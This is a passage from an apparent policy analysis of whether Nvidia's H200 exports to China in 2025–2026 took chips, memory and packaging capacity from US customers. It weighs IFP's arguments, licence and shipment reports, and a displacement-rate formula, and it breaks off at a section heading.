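IFP's test uses the Chinese price, so it could miss a loss to US buyers. If the United States had kept its ban, Nvidia might have cut its US price below $27,000 to clear the stock. In that case, allowing exports deprived US buyers of chips they would have bought at the lower price. Nvidia might instead have kept the chips and written down their value, as it did with the H20, although the H200 is much easier to sell outside China.

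### One willing buyer or many

By IFP's standard, exports divert supply if even one US customer wants a chip at the Chinese price but cannot get it, however many chips remain in stock. In IFP's example, Nvidia has 950,000 H200s (the original 700,000 plus about 250,000 made in early 2026) and exports the 780,000 that BIS's cap might allow, which leaves 170,000.

The alternative standard counts the exported chips that US buyers would otherwise have bought. The table applies both standards to IFP's example, assuming that US buyers get first access to the remaining 170,000 chips.

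| Chips US buyers would take at $27,000 | Result if one willing buyer is enough | Exported chips they would have taken | Share of exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No diversion | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | Diversion, if Nvidia charges that buyer more | 0 | 0% |
| 170,000 | Diversion, if Nvidia charges any of them more | 0 | 0% |
| 250,000 | Diversion | 80,000 | 10% |
| 950,000 | Diversion | 780,000 | 100% |

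If US buyers want no more than 170,000 chips, there are enough left, and buyers go without only if Nvidia refuses to sell at $27,000. Refusing the export licence would help these buyers only if it led Nvidia to cut its US price. The fair-price clause in the GAIN AI Act would have dealt with this problem more directly.

The one-buyer standard fits the January rule, which bars exports that would cause any delay to a US order. It is also easier for BIS to apply, since finding one willing buyer takes less evidence than estimating national demand. But in a market as large as the US, someone will almost always want a few chips at a lower price, so nearly every export at a discount would fail the standard, and an opponent of exports could block an order for 75,000 chips by offering to buy one chip.

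On a rough calculation, the two standards could give very different answers. A price of $27,000 instead of $32,000 is a cut of about 16 per cent. If customers responded very strongly, with each 1 per cent off the price raising sales by 5 per cent, worldwide sales would rise from 23,000 H100s and H200s a quarter to about 41,000, or 164,000 a year. The 170,000 chips left in IFP's example would just cover a year of that demand, even if every buyer were American. On these figures, one willing buyer almost certainly existed, but the exports would have displaced few or no purchases in the first year.

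The calculation depends heavily on the low sales of late 2025. If one large cloud company changed its mind about H200s, it could order more than all the other buyers combined. Nvidia could get better evidence of US demand by offering the chips to US customers at $27,000 for a few weeks before exporting them, as the GAIN AI Act would have required. It could then fill the orders it received and export the rest.

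### Licences and deliveries in 2026

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, nearly three times Nvidia's stock, but deliveries took much longer. On 24 February David Peters, who oversees export enforcement at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Licence records dated 11 May, which Representative Mast released in November, still marked the approved chips as "Approved, not shipped", EconoTimes reported.

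The records list 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, for a total of 272,000. EconoTimes does not itemise all the approvals, so Nvidia's total could be as high as about 580,000, the number left after subtracting AMD's 300,000 from all the chips approved.

On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). He called the quantity "trivial", and it included shipments to Hong Kong as well as the mainland, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

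By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which did not want companies to rely more on US technology. In July The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models. The government might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, and it wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for running finished models.

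ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. But most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have the power to run them. The August deliveries are compatible with Kessler's testimony that shipments had begun in July, because a chip could leave the United States weeks before it reached a Chinese data centre.

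In early November, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and small quantities had entered through intermediaries. If the 600,000 estimate and Kessler's testimony are both right, nearly all of the Hong Kong stock arrived after mid-July.

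Chinese companies still wanted the chips. One of Reuters' sources said that by the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is over US$100,000 per chip, although the price includes the rest of the server, and buyers may have paid less than the asking price. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a university's procurement result from October that listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, which is lower but still more than twice the $27,000 in the reported Chinese orders.

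On 17 November Colette Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason, and Nvidia's forecast included no further sales of them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter to 25 October, or about 89,000 chips at $27,000 each.

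The sales figure is hard to reconcile with 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which would have cost about $16 billion at the same price. Nvidia probably still owned most of them, unless Reuters' sources overestimated the number. Server makers or distributors may have owned some. US officials should be able to find out how many H200s went to Hong Kong under licence, because the January rule requires such chips to pass through the United States first.

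It is also unclear how many of the chips in Hong Kong came from the stock of late 2025. If Nvidia made only about 250,000 new H200s in 2026, at least 350,000 of the 600,000 must have been older. If it made many more after restarting production in March, the older share could be much smaller. When the chips were made matters because newer ones may also have taken capacity from other products.

### Pressure to approve licences faster

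Two of The Information's three sources on the pressure to speed up H200 approvals said Kessler had sometimes told BIS staff to approve exports over other government departments' objections, according to Stanciuc's summary of the report. Stanciuc does not say there what the objections were or mention the supply check. The other departments may well have been worried about national security rather than supply, so the report is not evidence that BIS skipped the check or that anyone objected to its results.

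The pressure could still have affected how carefully BIS assessed supply. Judging whether Americans wanted the chips requires comparing order books, prices and delivery dates, and BIS had 101 fewer employees to do it, a loss of 19 per cent of its staff, according to a Bloomberg analysis reported by Tom's Hardware. Approvals for chipmakers were taking months, partly because Kessler insisted on examining nearly every application himself. So he may have been trying to clear a backlog, although that would not explain why he overrode other departments.

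The report also may not concern the licences Mast disclosed. BIS had issued those by May 2026, while The Information's November report described pressure "in recent months", so Kessler may have been pushing later applications. BIS continued to approve buyers, including a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and two other Chinese firms in July.

### Chips that neither country uses

When Nvidia sets aside an H200 for a Chinese customer, it diverts US supply if a US company would have bought the chip. This is true even if the chip never gets from Hong Kong to a Chinese data centre. Kessler's statement that few H200s had shipped was therefore weak evidence about US supply, though it was useful evidence of how little computing power China had gained.

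An idle stockpile can reduce one country's chip supply without adding to the other's, although arguments about diversion often assume that one country gains the chips the other loses. 600,000 idle H200s would equal nearly a third of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, which was equivalent to about two million H200s according to estimates that IFP cites. Supporters of export controls may prefer an idle chip to one in use in China, but leaving it idle doesn't help a US company that wanted it.

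If no US company wanted the H200s, the stockpile did not reduce the computing power available to Americans, and the loss fell on the chips' owners and the Chinese companies waiting for them. Most of the evidence from late 2025 suggests that US companies did not want them. That evidence is a less reliable guide to late 2026, when US customers were waiting for newer chips and Nvidia could not meet all their demand.

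Delay also reduces the chips' value. A company that plans to use an H200 for four years loses a quarter of that time if the chip spends a year in a warehouse. Faster chips also arrive in the meantime, as Rubin did in August 2026. A US buyer who would have taken an H200 in January may no longer want one in December, even if one is then available.

Whether these chips can still go to other buyers depends on who owns them. Nvidia can offer any it owns to customers in the United States or elsewhere, but Chinese companies have little reason to give up theirs while mainland prices are so high and the government might still let the chips in.

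IFP's proposed questions for BIS would not reveal such a stockpile, because they cover only the chips an applicant has in the United States. BIS should ask about unsold stock in every country, and whether the Chinese buyer has permission to import the chips. It could also make exporters wait for that permission before shipping, to keep the chips available to US customers in the meantime.

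## New H200 production in 2026 and the capacity it used

Exporting the H200s already in stock in late 2025 required no additional wafers, memory or packaging. But around the end of that year Nvidia began building more H200s for China, while suppliers of all three inputs were telling investors that they were sold out. IFP judged in March 2026 that this production almost certainly took capacity from US customers. Nvidia said that its sales to China would not affect them. Nvidia's claim is least convincing for memory and most plausible for packaging.

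### Production from December 2025 to November 2026

Nvidia started planning new H200 production soon after President Trump's announcement in December. A source told Reuters that month that the company was leaning towards adding capacity because Chinese demand was so strong. Reuters also reported that Nvidia later told Chinese customers it would open orders for the new capacity in the second quarter of 2026. SiliconANGLE (2025) described a plan to fill the first orders from the 700,000 chips in stock and ship another 1.3 million later in 2026.

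Production rose sooner than those dates suggest. Huang told journalists in early January that Nvidia had already restarted its H200 supply chain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H200 demand in China is very high*. IFP thinks the increase probably began in December.

Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* (2026) reported that in early February a national security review at the department was holding up licences for H200 sales to China, and that Chinese customers were not placing orders until they knew the conditions. This is hard to reconcile with earlier reports that they had ordered more than two million chips, unless many of those orders were only requests.

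On 5 March the Financial Times, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and had moved the capacity at TSMC to Vera Rubin, its next generation of hardware. Tanna wrote for Reuters that the agency could not immediately verify the report. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by then, according to Nenni in *Nvidia halts China-bound H200 production, shifts TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin*.

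On 17 March Huang said Nvidia had licences for many Chinese customers, had received purchase orders and was restarting production, according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026). Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026) reported that he said the outlook had changed in the previous couple of weeks.

No public figure seems to exist for how many H200s Nvidia made after that. According to Nenni's article, resuming production would take up to three months. Epoch AI estimates that chips take 16 weeks to make once wafers are started, so they would have been ready in early July if TSMC started new wafers immediately, or in early October if it started them in mid-June. Either way, some of the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November could have come from restarted production.

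But new production need not account for any of the Hong Kong chips. By early March Nvidia had built or stocked about 950,000 H200s for which it had no reported Chinese sales. The Hong Kong chips and the roughly 89,000 that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October add up to fewer than 700,000. Nvidia could have supplied them all without restarting production, unless it had sold much of the older stock elsewhere. IFP suggests that Nvidia might have needed to make more either for that reason or because it wanted to keep some H200s in the United States.

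Kress did not say whether the shipment halt she announced in November was permanent, according to AsiaOne. But if Nvidia still owned most of the chips in Hong Kong, it had little reason to build more.

The 250,000 chips made by early March are therefore the only new production with a reported size. By Epoch AI's estimates, a chip ready on 5 March had its logic die made in mid-November 2025 and went into packaging in early January. So TSMC would have had to make the dies for these chips before Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s in China.

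Perhaps the 250,000 included unfinished chips, or TSMC worked faster than usual. Nvidia may also have had H200 dies left over from earlier production. If it did, the new chips needed few new wafers in early 2026, and the case for diversion would depend on the memory and packaging they used.

### Which inputs the H200 shares

IFP's first condition is that the export chip and US chips compete for at least one input. The three most relevant US chips are Nvidia's B200 and Rubin and Google's TPU v7. All three share at least one input with the H200, but shifting a shared input from one chip to another can take weeks or years.

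#### Logic wafers

For logic wafers, the H200 competes with the other two chips only for production capacity, because all three have different die designs and processes. The H200 and B200 are closely linked because TSMC makes all its 5nm-family chips, including these two, with the same type of transistor and the same main machines for printing, etching and depositing circuits. Their processes differ in settings such as temperature and pressure, so TSMC can switch a line from H200 to Blackwell dies without replacing its core machines.

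Rubin and the TPU v7 use 3nm processes, so TSMC would have to convert a 4nm line before it could make them there. Most of the tools can stay. TSMC starts no new 4nm wafers, finishes those already on the line, installs the machines needed only for 3nm, and changes the settings on the rest. It then runs test wafers until enough of the chips work.

Only lasting H200 demand would delay such a conversion. Suppose TSMC plans a July conversion of a line that makes 10,000 wafers a month. H200 orders in January and February only would not delay it. If Nvidia kept ordering until December and TSMC postponed the conversion by six months, other customers could lose up to 60,000 wafers at 3nm.

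#### High-bandwidth memory

The H200 competes most directly with other chips for memory, since the B200 and the TPU v7 use the same 8-Hi stacks of HBM3e. Google would benefit from a halt in H200 production only if Nvidia bought fewer stacks and the memory maker sold the freed stacks to Google or its chip design partner, Broadcom.

Competition between the H200 and the B200 for memory may have mattered less by 2026 than IFP's comparison implies. In December 2025, SiliconANGLE called Blackwell Ultra, an improved Blackwell chip, Nvidia's flagship. Blackwell Ultra uses 12-Hi memory stacks, and IFP may have meant this chip where it lists the B200 with 12-Hi memory. To the extent that Nvidia had moved from the B200 to Blackwell Ultra, H200s competed with its newest Blackwell chips for memory production capacity, not for finished stacks.

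The link is still close because 8-Hi and 12-Hi stacks of HBM3e contain the same DRAM dies, and memory makers assemble both on largely the same equipment. The 12-Hi stack needs thinner dies and some extra steps. Nobody can turn a finished 8-Hi stack into a 12-Hi one, but a memory maker could change the mix for future deliveries.

Rubin's HBM4 competes with the H200's memory mainly at SK Hynix and Micron, because Samsung makes the DRAM for HBM4 on a separate process. But Nenni's article cites Korean reports from March that Samsung and SK Hynix were emerging as the suppliers for the main Rubin chip, and that Micron was not among them. If those reports were right, SK Hynix was the only company where making H200 memory could directly take DRAM wafers from the main Rubin chip. SK Hynix has nearly 60 per cent of the HBM market, which is large enough for this to matter.

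Later production steps could also limit supply. All generations of HBM need machines that etch the vertical channels through the dies. SK Hynix depends on a near-monopoly supplier, Hanmi, for the machines that bond the layers together, and IFP thinks these machines limit SK Hynix's output at least as much as DRAM wafers do. If so, the effect on Rubin would depend on how much bonding time each stack took, and an eight-layer stack should take less than a taller one.

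#### Advanced packaging

The H200 and TPU v7 both use CoWoS-S, which IFP classes as unit rivalry. The B200 and Rubin use CoWoS-L, which needs a different interposer but shares machines with CoWoS-S for cutting dies, bonding them and attaching the package to its base. CNAS oversimplifies by treating the H200 and Blackwell as using the same packaging infrastructure. TSMC can convert some CoWoS-S capacity to CoWoS-L, and Huang said in early 2025 that Nvidia planned to do this. However, TSMC cannot use a finished CoWoS-S interposer in a B200.

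How much the H200 competes with Google's TPU v7 for capacity also depends on who packages it. IFP assumes TSMC does, but reports in a footnote to the same study that, according to industry sources, Amkor was packaging most H200s for China. Amkor has an agreement to use TSMC's CoWoS technology. If the sources were right, most of these H200s did not compete with the TPU v7 for TSMC's own packaging lines.

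| Input | B200 | Rubin | Google's TPU v7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | Capacity rivalry, quick to switch | Capacity rivalry, after converting tools to 3nm | Capacity rivalry, after converting tools to 3nm |
| Memory | Unit rivalry | Capacity rivalry, mainly at SK Hynix | Unit rivalry |
| Packaging | Capacity rivalry | Capacity rivalry | Unit rivalry if TSMC packages the H200; weaker if Amkor does |

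### How scarce the inputs were

IFP's second condition is that at least one shared input is in short supply, and there is strong evidence that this was true in early 2026. The inputs are best considered separately because the most quoted figure is for one that the H200 does not use.

That figure comes from C.C. Wei's remark about a threefold shortage at TSMC, which, according to IFP, referred to 3nm wafers. The H200 needs 4nm wafers, and industry sources expected TSMC's 5nm lines, which make them, to be fully booked until at least mid-2026. TrendForce also reported that Blackwell was keeping demand for 4nm strong after TSMC had begun making Rubin. So 4nm wafers were scarce too, but probably less so than 3nm wafers.

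Memory was short across the industry. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that its output for 2026 was "essentially sold out", and Samsung and Micron were also fully booked for the year. Nvidia reportedly cancelled all new gaming chips for 2026, the first such gap in nearly 30 years, and was expected to cut production of some existing ones by 30 to 40 per cent to save memory for AI chips. Gaming chips don't use HBM, so these cuts would not have immediately produced more HBM stacks, but they show that Nvidia was giving up gaming sales to get memory for AI chips.

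TSMC said in late 2025 that its CoWoS packaging capacity was sold out into 2026, and it reportedly could not give Google all the capacity Google had requested through Broadcom. Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's expected CoWoS output.

Because of these shortages, IFP treated supply as almost completely inelastic in 2026. That is reasonable for January to March, when Nvidia made the 250,000 H200s, but less accurate for the whole year. Nvidia's booking alone averaged about 67,000 to 71,000 packaging wafers a month, roughly TSMC's entire capacity at the end of 2025 on Epoch AI's estimate. TSMC must have expected to add a lot of packaging capacity during 2026, because it promised Nvidia that much and still had other customers to serve.

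Memory makers had less room to expand. Samsung planned to raise its HBM capacity by nearly 50 per cent by the end of 2026, but it had only about a fifth of the market, so this would add about 10 per cent to the total. Most of the increase was for HBM4. SK Hynix and Micron were building new factories that would not reach mass production before 2027.

The supplier statements that IFP collected end in March 2026. For the rest of the year, the best guide is Nvidia's reported revenue, which was $115.8 billion in the quarter to October, compared with $57.0 billion a year earlier. Some of that increase came from higher prices and more expensive products, but Nvidia could hardly have doubled its revenue if its supply had been fixed for the year.

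Demand still grew faster than supply. In November Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the next fiscal year from 70 to about 75 per cent, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). In August, customers had wanted to buy enough to double Nvidia's sales. If that was still true in November, Nvidia expected to supply about 88 per cent of what they wanted, up from 85 per cent.

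Kress said in November that Nvidia's supply agreements ran to the end of the decade, Kerravala reported. Nvidia would have less reason to commit for so long if it expected the shortage to end soon. It also changed its pricing plans for the next fiscal year because of rising costs, according to Shilov. Kress had attributed the jump in commitments that summer mainly to memory, though neither the long agreements nor the pricing change shows which input was scarcest.

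### Who would otherwise have received the capacity

IFP's third condition is that the inputs would otherwise have gone into chips for US customers. To assess this, IFP relies largely on the size of Nvidia's order book. In October 2025, Nvidia expected $500 billion of Blackwell and Rubin orders for 2025 and 2026. In March 2026, Huang forecast at least $1 trillion of sales through 2027.

Those totals include orders that Nvidia was filling on schedule. Huang's comment that month that "we are going to be short" is better evidence, because it means Nvidia expected to leave some demand unmet. IFP also cites a reported backlog of 3.6 million Blackwell chips in late 2025, when Nvidia had 700,000 H200s that few customers wanted. Nvidia would presumably have preferred to use the inputs for those H200s to make Blackwells.

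IFP uses the US share of the world's AI computing power, about 75 per cent, to show that most of the lost chips would have gone to Americans. On that basis, if H200 production displaced 100 of Nvidia's newer chips, about 75 would have gone into use in the United States and 25 elsewhere. IFP's conclusion that the production "necessarily" diverted inputs from US chips is therefore too strong for any single batch, though Americans would very likely have received some of a batch as large as 250,000.

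Which US companies lost chips depends on whether Nvidia used inputs it had already booked. If it did, a company such as xAI, which relies almost entirely on Nvidia, would have been more exposed than one that also used other designers' chips. If Nvidia obtained extra capacity instead, other AI chip designers could have borne the loss.

Phone companies could also have lost supply, particularly of 3nm wafers. IFP cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI would use about 60 per cent of TSMC's 3nm output in 2026, while TrendForce put the share at 36 per cent. On the lower estimate, almost two-thirds of 3nm wafers would go to other products, so Apple or Qualcomm might have lost more wafers than designers of AI chips if TSMC had delayed converting 4nm lines to 3nm.

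#### Nvidia's "no impact" reply

Nvidia gave Reuters two versions of its reply in December 2025. In the first, it described an aim, saying that it was managing its supply chain "to ensure" that licensed H200 sales to China would have "no impact on our ability to supply customers in the United States". In the second, it said that it continuously managed its supply chain and predicted outright that the sales would have no such impact.

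Both versions refer only to Nvidia's ability to supply its own customers. Like the first promise in the BIS rule, they would allow Nvidia to outbid Google for memory.

Nvidia made the first statement when it was planning to sell from a large stock and considering extra capacity. The claim was probably close to true for chips from stock, since few US customers wanted them. For new production, it can be true only if the H200s were made with inputs that Nvidia could not have used to make other chips for US customers.

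Wccftech's *NVIDIA H200 AI GPUs Witness Massive Demand In China* accepted that adding production lines would protect other customers, which would be true if the extra capacity were new. But in early 2026, suppliers that were already sold out could offer Nvidia more only from capacity they were adding anyway or by taking it from other customers. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) said that extra Chinese demand "competes directly with existing customers" when supply is constrained. TechInsights expected this competition could also let Nvidia raise its prices enough to cover the 25 per cent charge on Chinese sales. US customers might then pay more even if their deliveries arrived on time.

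The H200's older process only partly supports Nvidia's case. Because of it, H200s did not immediately take wafers from Rubin or Google's TPU v7. But Blackwell, the generation Nvidia was shipping to US customers at the time, also uses a 4nm process. Nvidia could have used 4nm wafers to make more Blackwells unless it was short of memory or packaging for them, as it may have been when it gave up its H20 capacity in 2025.

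Nvidia's best argument is about packaging. H200s need CoWoS-S, while Nvidia's newer chips need CoWoS-L, and Amkor was reportedly doing most of the H200 packaging. If Amkor's lines could make only CoWoS-S packages and had no other customer, using them for H200s did not reduce supply to US buyers. But Amkor may have relied on TSMC for parts such as the silicon interposer. Google, which reportedly got less packaging than it wanted from TSMC, might also have sent some of its TPU v7 chips to Amkor if Nvidia had not been using it. Amkor's capacity is unknown.

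Memory is the weakest point in Nvidia's case. At six stacks each, 250,000 H200s needed 1.5 million stacks of HBM3e, and all three suppliers had already sold their output for the year. Neither the older process nor the use of Amkor reduces the memory required. The number of B200s that Nvidia could have built instead depends on how freely it could have moved those stacks to them.

The most favourable explanation for Nvidia is that it ordered too many 8-Hi stacks before moving to Blackwell Ultra and could not use the surplus in its newest chips. Making H200s would then have been sensible. Even so, Nvidia could have made more B200s if it had the dies and packaging, or the memory makers might have sold the stacks to Google instead. The H200 production could have had no effect on US supply only if both alternatives were impractical, which seems unlikely for all 1.5 million stacks but could be true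 of some.

### The reported shift to Rubin in March

IFP describes the reported move from H200 to Rubin production as direct evidence that the H200's inputs would otherwise have served US customers. One of the Financial Times' sources partly supported this reading, saying that Nvidia had to move on "especially when there's a shortage of supply for its advanced stuff". The same person said that the move "could, in a way, accelerate" Rubin deliveries, a much more cautious claim than IFP's.

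The H200 and Rubin share no finished parts. Rubin cannot use 4nm wafers or 8-Hi stacks of HBM3e. Its companion processor, the Vera CPU, would not have used the 4nm capacity either, because like Rubin it uses 3nm wafers, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*. Suppliers would first have had to change what they made. The table estimates how soon a chip could have benefited if they had begun changing production on 5 March, using the production times given earlier and Nenni's figure of more than six months to make HBM4.

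| Input | What suppliers would have had to do | Earliest Rubin chips to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | Convert 4nm tools to 3nm | Late June, plus the time needed to convert the tools |
| Memory | Make DRAM dies for HBM4 in place of HBM3e | About November |
| Packaging | Use shared CoWoS machines for CoWoS-L | About the end of April, if dies and HBM4 were ready |

Packaging capacity could have shifted fastest. But if Amkor was packaging most of the H200s, stopping H200 production would have freed little packaging capacity at TSMC, where the Financial Times reported the change. The Amkor report therefore weakens the case that packaging explains the March shift, and strengthens Nvidia's claim that H200s did not affect its other chips. TSMC may still have packaged enough H200s for the change to matter, or supplied interposers to Amkor.

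Rubin also needed its own memory, HBM4, which industry observers expected to enter mass production only around March, according to Nenni's article. If HBM4 limited Rubin output that summer, an earlier packaging slot would not have increased it. Memory made on DRAM capacity freed in March would also have arrived too late for most of the $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems that Nvidia sold in the quarter to 25 October.

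"Capacity" may also have meant Nvidia's bookings at TSMC rather than particular machines. Nvidia could have given up some 4nm wafers and obtained more 3nm ones. TSMC would then have taken the wafers for the additional Rubins from another 3nm customer, such as Apple or Google, and given the H200's 4nm wafers to someone else. TSMC found new uses for Huawei's older capacity in 2020 in much the same way.

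The 4nm wafers most likely went to Blackwell. TrendForce cited a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times that Nvidia had adjusted its wafer starts to give Blackwell more capacity, without reducing its total orders. This would have been far easier than moving capacity to Rubin, because the H200 and Blackwell use the same family of processes. It would also support IFP's broader point, since US companies were waiting for Blackwells too.

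The quick restart is another reason to doubt that much equipment moved. Huang announced it 12 days after the reported halt, too soon for TSMC to have converted a line to 3nm and back. TSMC would also have had little reason to begin converting if Nvidia might soon want H200s again. More likely, Nvidia changed its orders for wafers that TSMC had not yet started, which is easy to reverse and would have affected deliveries only several months later.

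Rubin production did not depend on the halt either, though extra capacity might have increased later output. Nvidia (2026) said on 16 March that the seven new chips in the Vera Rubin platform were in full production, so TSMC must have begun making them well before H200 production stopped.

The March report is therefore good evidence that Nvidia had another use for at least some of the H200's capacity, but only weak evidence that each H200 had been displacing a Rubin. Nvidia stopped production because it doubted it could sell the chips in China, not because a US customer had claimed the capacity. It had been willing to build H200s in January and February, when the same inputs were already scarce.

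Huang announced the restart of H200 production in the same month that he told customers Nvidia would be short of Blackwell and Rubin chips. Once it had Chinese orders, Nvidia was prepared to make H200s again despite that shortage. Either it had inputs it could not use for its newer chips, or it was willing to make some other customers wait.

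## Estimating how many US chips each H200 costs

Building H200s for China in 2026 very probably left US customers with fewer newer chips, mainly because of the memory H200s use. IFP estimates that every 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s, and concludes that the United States loses more computing power than China gains. That estimate is an upper limit. Accounting for buyers outside the United States and shortages of other inputs lowers it, and the US loss could well be smaller than China's gain.

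### IFP's calculation

An H200 has six 8-Hi stacks of HBM3e, and a B200 has eight of the same stacks. The memory for one H200 would therefore supply 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 of a B200, so the 600,000 stacks in 100,000 H200s would supply 75,000 B200s.

IFP converts this into computing power using FP8 speeds, measured in TFLOPS (trillions of operations per second). For each H200 that goes to China:

- the United States forgoes 0.75 × 4,500 = 3,375 TFLOPS
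- China gains 1,979 TFLOPS

The US loss is about 1.7 times China's gain.

The calculation assumes that memory makers cannot produce more HBM3e stacks at any price, so every stack in an H200 is taken from some other chip. IFP therefore describes its figures as the largest possible losses. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), published shortly before the H200 decision became public, was more cautious and lowered its estimate of the US advantage only in scenarios with inelastic supply.

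The calculation also assumes that Nvidia had the logic dies and packaging to turn the freed memory into B200s, and that all of those B200s would have gone to the United States. IFP does not spell out either assumption.

The ratio also depends on the measure of computing power. Blackwell chips can calculate in FP4, a 4-bit format, at about twice their FP8 speed, while Hopper chips cannot calculate in FP4. If US companies did all their work in FP4, the ratio would double to about 3.4. IFP used FP8 in 2025 because AI companies were not yet using FP4 at scale. Hopper chips can also get part of the benefit of FP4 by storing a model's numbers in 4 bits and calculating in 8 bits.

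Comparing the chips by memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read its memory) gives a lower ratio. Bandwidth usually matters more than computing speed when a trained model is generating answers. According to IFP's server figures, a B200 reads 8 terabytes a second and an H200 reads 4.8, so the ratio is 0.75 × 8 ÷ 4.8 = 1.25. The 1.7 figure is a reasonable guide for training AI models, but it probably overstates the loss for much of the work of running them.

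### Adding other buyers and extra supply

The formula below relaxes two of IFP's assumptions. It is an illustration and does not come from IFP.

*US chips lost = exports × input ratio × displacement rate × US share of displaced buyers*

The input ratio is the number of newer chips that could have been made with the inputs for one export chip. For the H200 and B200, it is 0.75. IFP's calculation in effect sets the last two terms to 1. The table shows how the result for 100,000 newly made H200s changes when those terms are lower.

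| Displacement rate | US share | B200s lost to the United States | US speed lost per unit China gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 75,000 | 1.71 |
| 1 | 75% | 56,250 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 37,500 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 28,125 | 0.64 |

The last column is 1.71 × displacement rate × US share. The US loss exceeds China's gain only if the displacement rate multiplied by the US share is above 1,979 ÷ 3,375, or about 0.59. If the US share is 75 per cent, the displacement rate must be above about 0.78, meaning that more than about 78 per cent of the memory must come from other buyers rather than from extra production.

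The 250,000 H200s that Nvidia made by early March 2026 contained enough memory for 187,500 B200s. With a US share of 75 per cent, the United States lost about 141,000 B200s at a displacement rate of 1, or about 70,000 at a rate of 0.5. For comparison, IFP estimated that companies would have installed 3.1 million Blackwells worldwide by the end of 2025.

The 0.59 threshold matters for the balance of computing power between the two countries, but not for the January rule, which bars any diversion of foundry capacity from US users. An export that left the United States with 28,125 fewer B200s could break the rule even though China gained more computing power than the United States lost.

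For H200s already in stock, the input ratio is 1, and the chip China gains is the same chip the United States gives up. The United States therefore cannot lose more computing power than China gains. It probably lost far less, since few US customers wanted these chips in late 2025.

#### Choosing the US share

IFP's 75 per cent is the US share of the world's installed AI computing power. It may be too low for this purpose because the total includes China, whose companies cannot legally buy B200s and so could not lose them. Excluding China, as CNAS did when it estimated the export cap, raises the US share to about 87 per cent. At a displacement rate of 1, the US loss would then be 1.48 times China's gain.

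By contrast, Huang's estimate that the United States had about 60 per cent of the world's computing power would make the US loss almost equal to China's gain, even if supply were completely fixed.

All of these figures are averages, but the formula uses the US share among buyers who actually lose chips, which may be different. The January rule gives Nvidia a reason to delay customers in allied countries before those in the United States, which would lower the US share. If Nvidia outbid Google for memory, the share could be higher, depending on where Google planned to install its chips.

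### How prices determine the displacement rate

If prices can move freely, the displacement rate for a small order depends on how strongly makers and buyers respond to price. Let *S* be the supply elasticity and *D* the demand elasticity, the percentage by which other buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by one per cent. Suppose a new export order equal to *x* per cent of the market raises the price by *p* per cent.

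1. Makers raise output by *S* × *p* per cent.
2. Other buyers cut their purchases by *D* × *p* per cent.
3. Together these must cover the order, so *S* × *p* + *D* × *p* = *x*, which gives *p* = *x* ÷ (*S* + *D*).
4. Other buyers therefore give up *D* × *x* ÷ (*S* + *D*) per cent of the market.

Dividing that by the size of the order gives the displacement rate:

*displacement rate = D ÷ (S + D)*

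For example, in a market of 1 million memory stacks, an export order for 10,000 adds 1 per cent to demand. If *S* is 0.25 and *D* is 1, the price rises by 0.8 per cent. Makers produce 2,000 more stacks and other buyers take 8,000 fewer, so the displacement rate is 80 per cent. Economists make the same split when they value the materials a public project buys, because some of those materials are newly made and the rest come from other users.

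IFP assumes that supply is fixed, so *S* is zero and the rate is 1 for any *D*. The rate is 0.5 only if supply responds to price as strongly as demand does.

The displacement rate can be low even when US demand is strong. If US companies will buy nearly the same number of chips at almost any price, *D* is small. As long as supply can respond at all, the price then rises until makers produce most of the extra order. With *S* at 0.25 and *D* at only 0.1, the rate is 29 per cent. US buyers keep most of their chips but pay more for them. Evidence that US companies are desperate for chips therefore supports IFP's estimate only if there is also evidence that supply is fixed.

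The buyers who end up with less memory are the ones most sensitive to price, and they may not be AI companies. TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei said on the January *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that he expected high memory prices to keep growth in PC and smartphone unit sales very low. If memory makers use more of their DRAM for HBM, part of the cost of an H200 falls on people buying phones and laptops. The number of machines the makers have for etching and bonding the stacks limits how much DRAM they can shift.

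### Why contracts can break the formula

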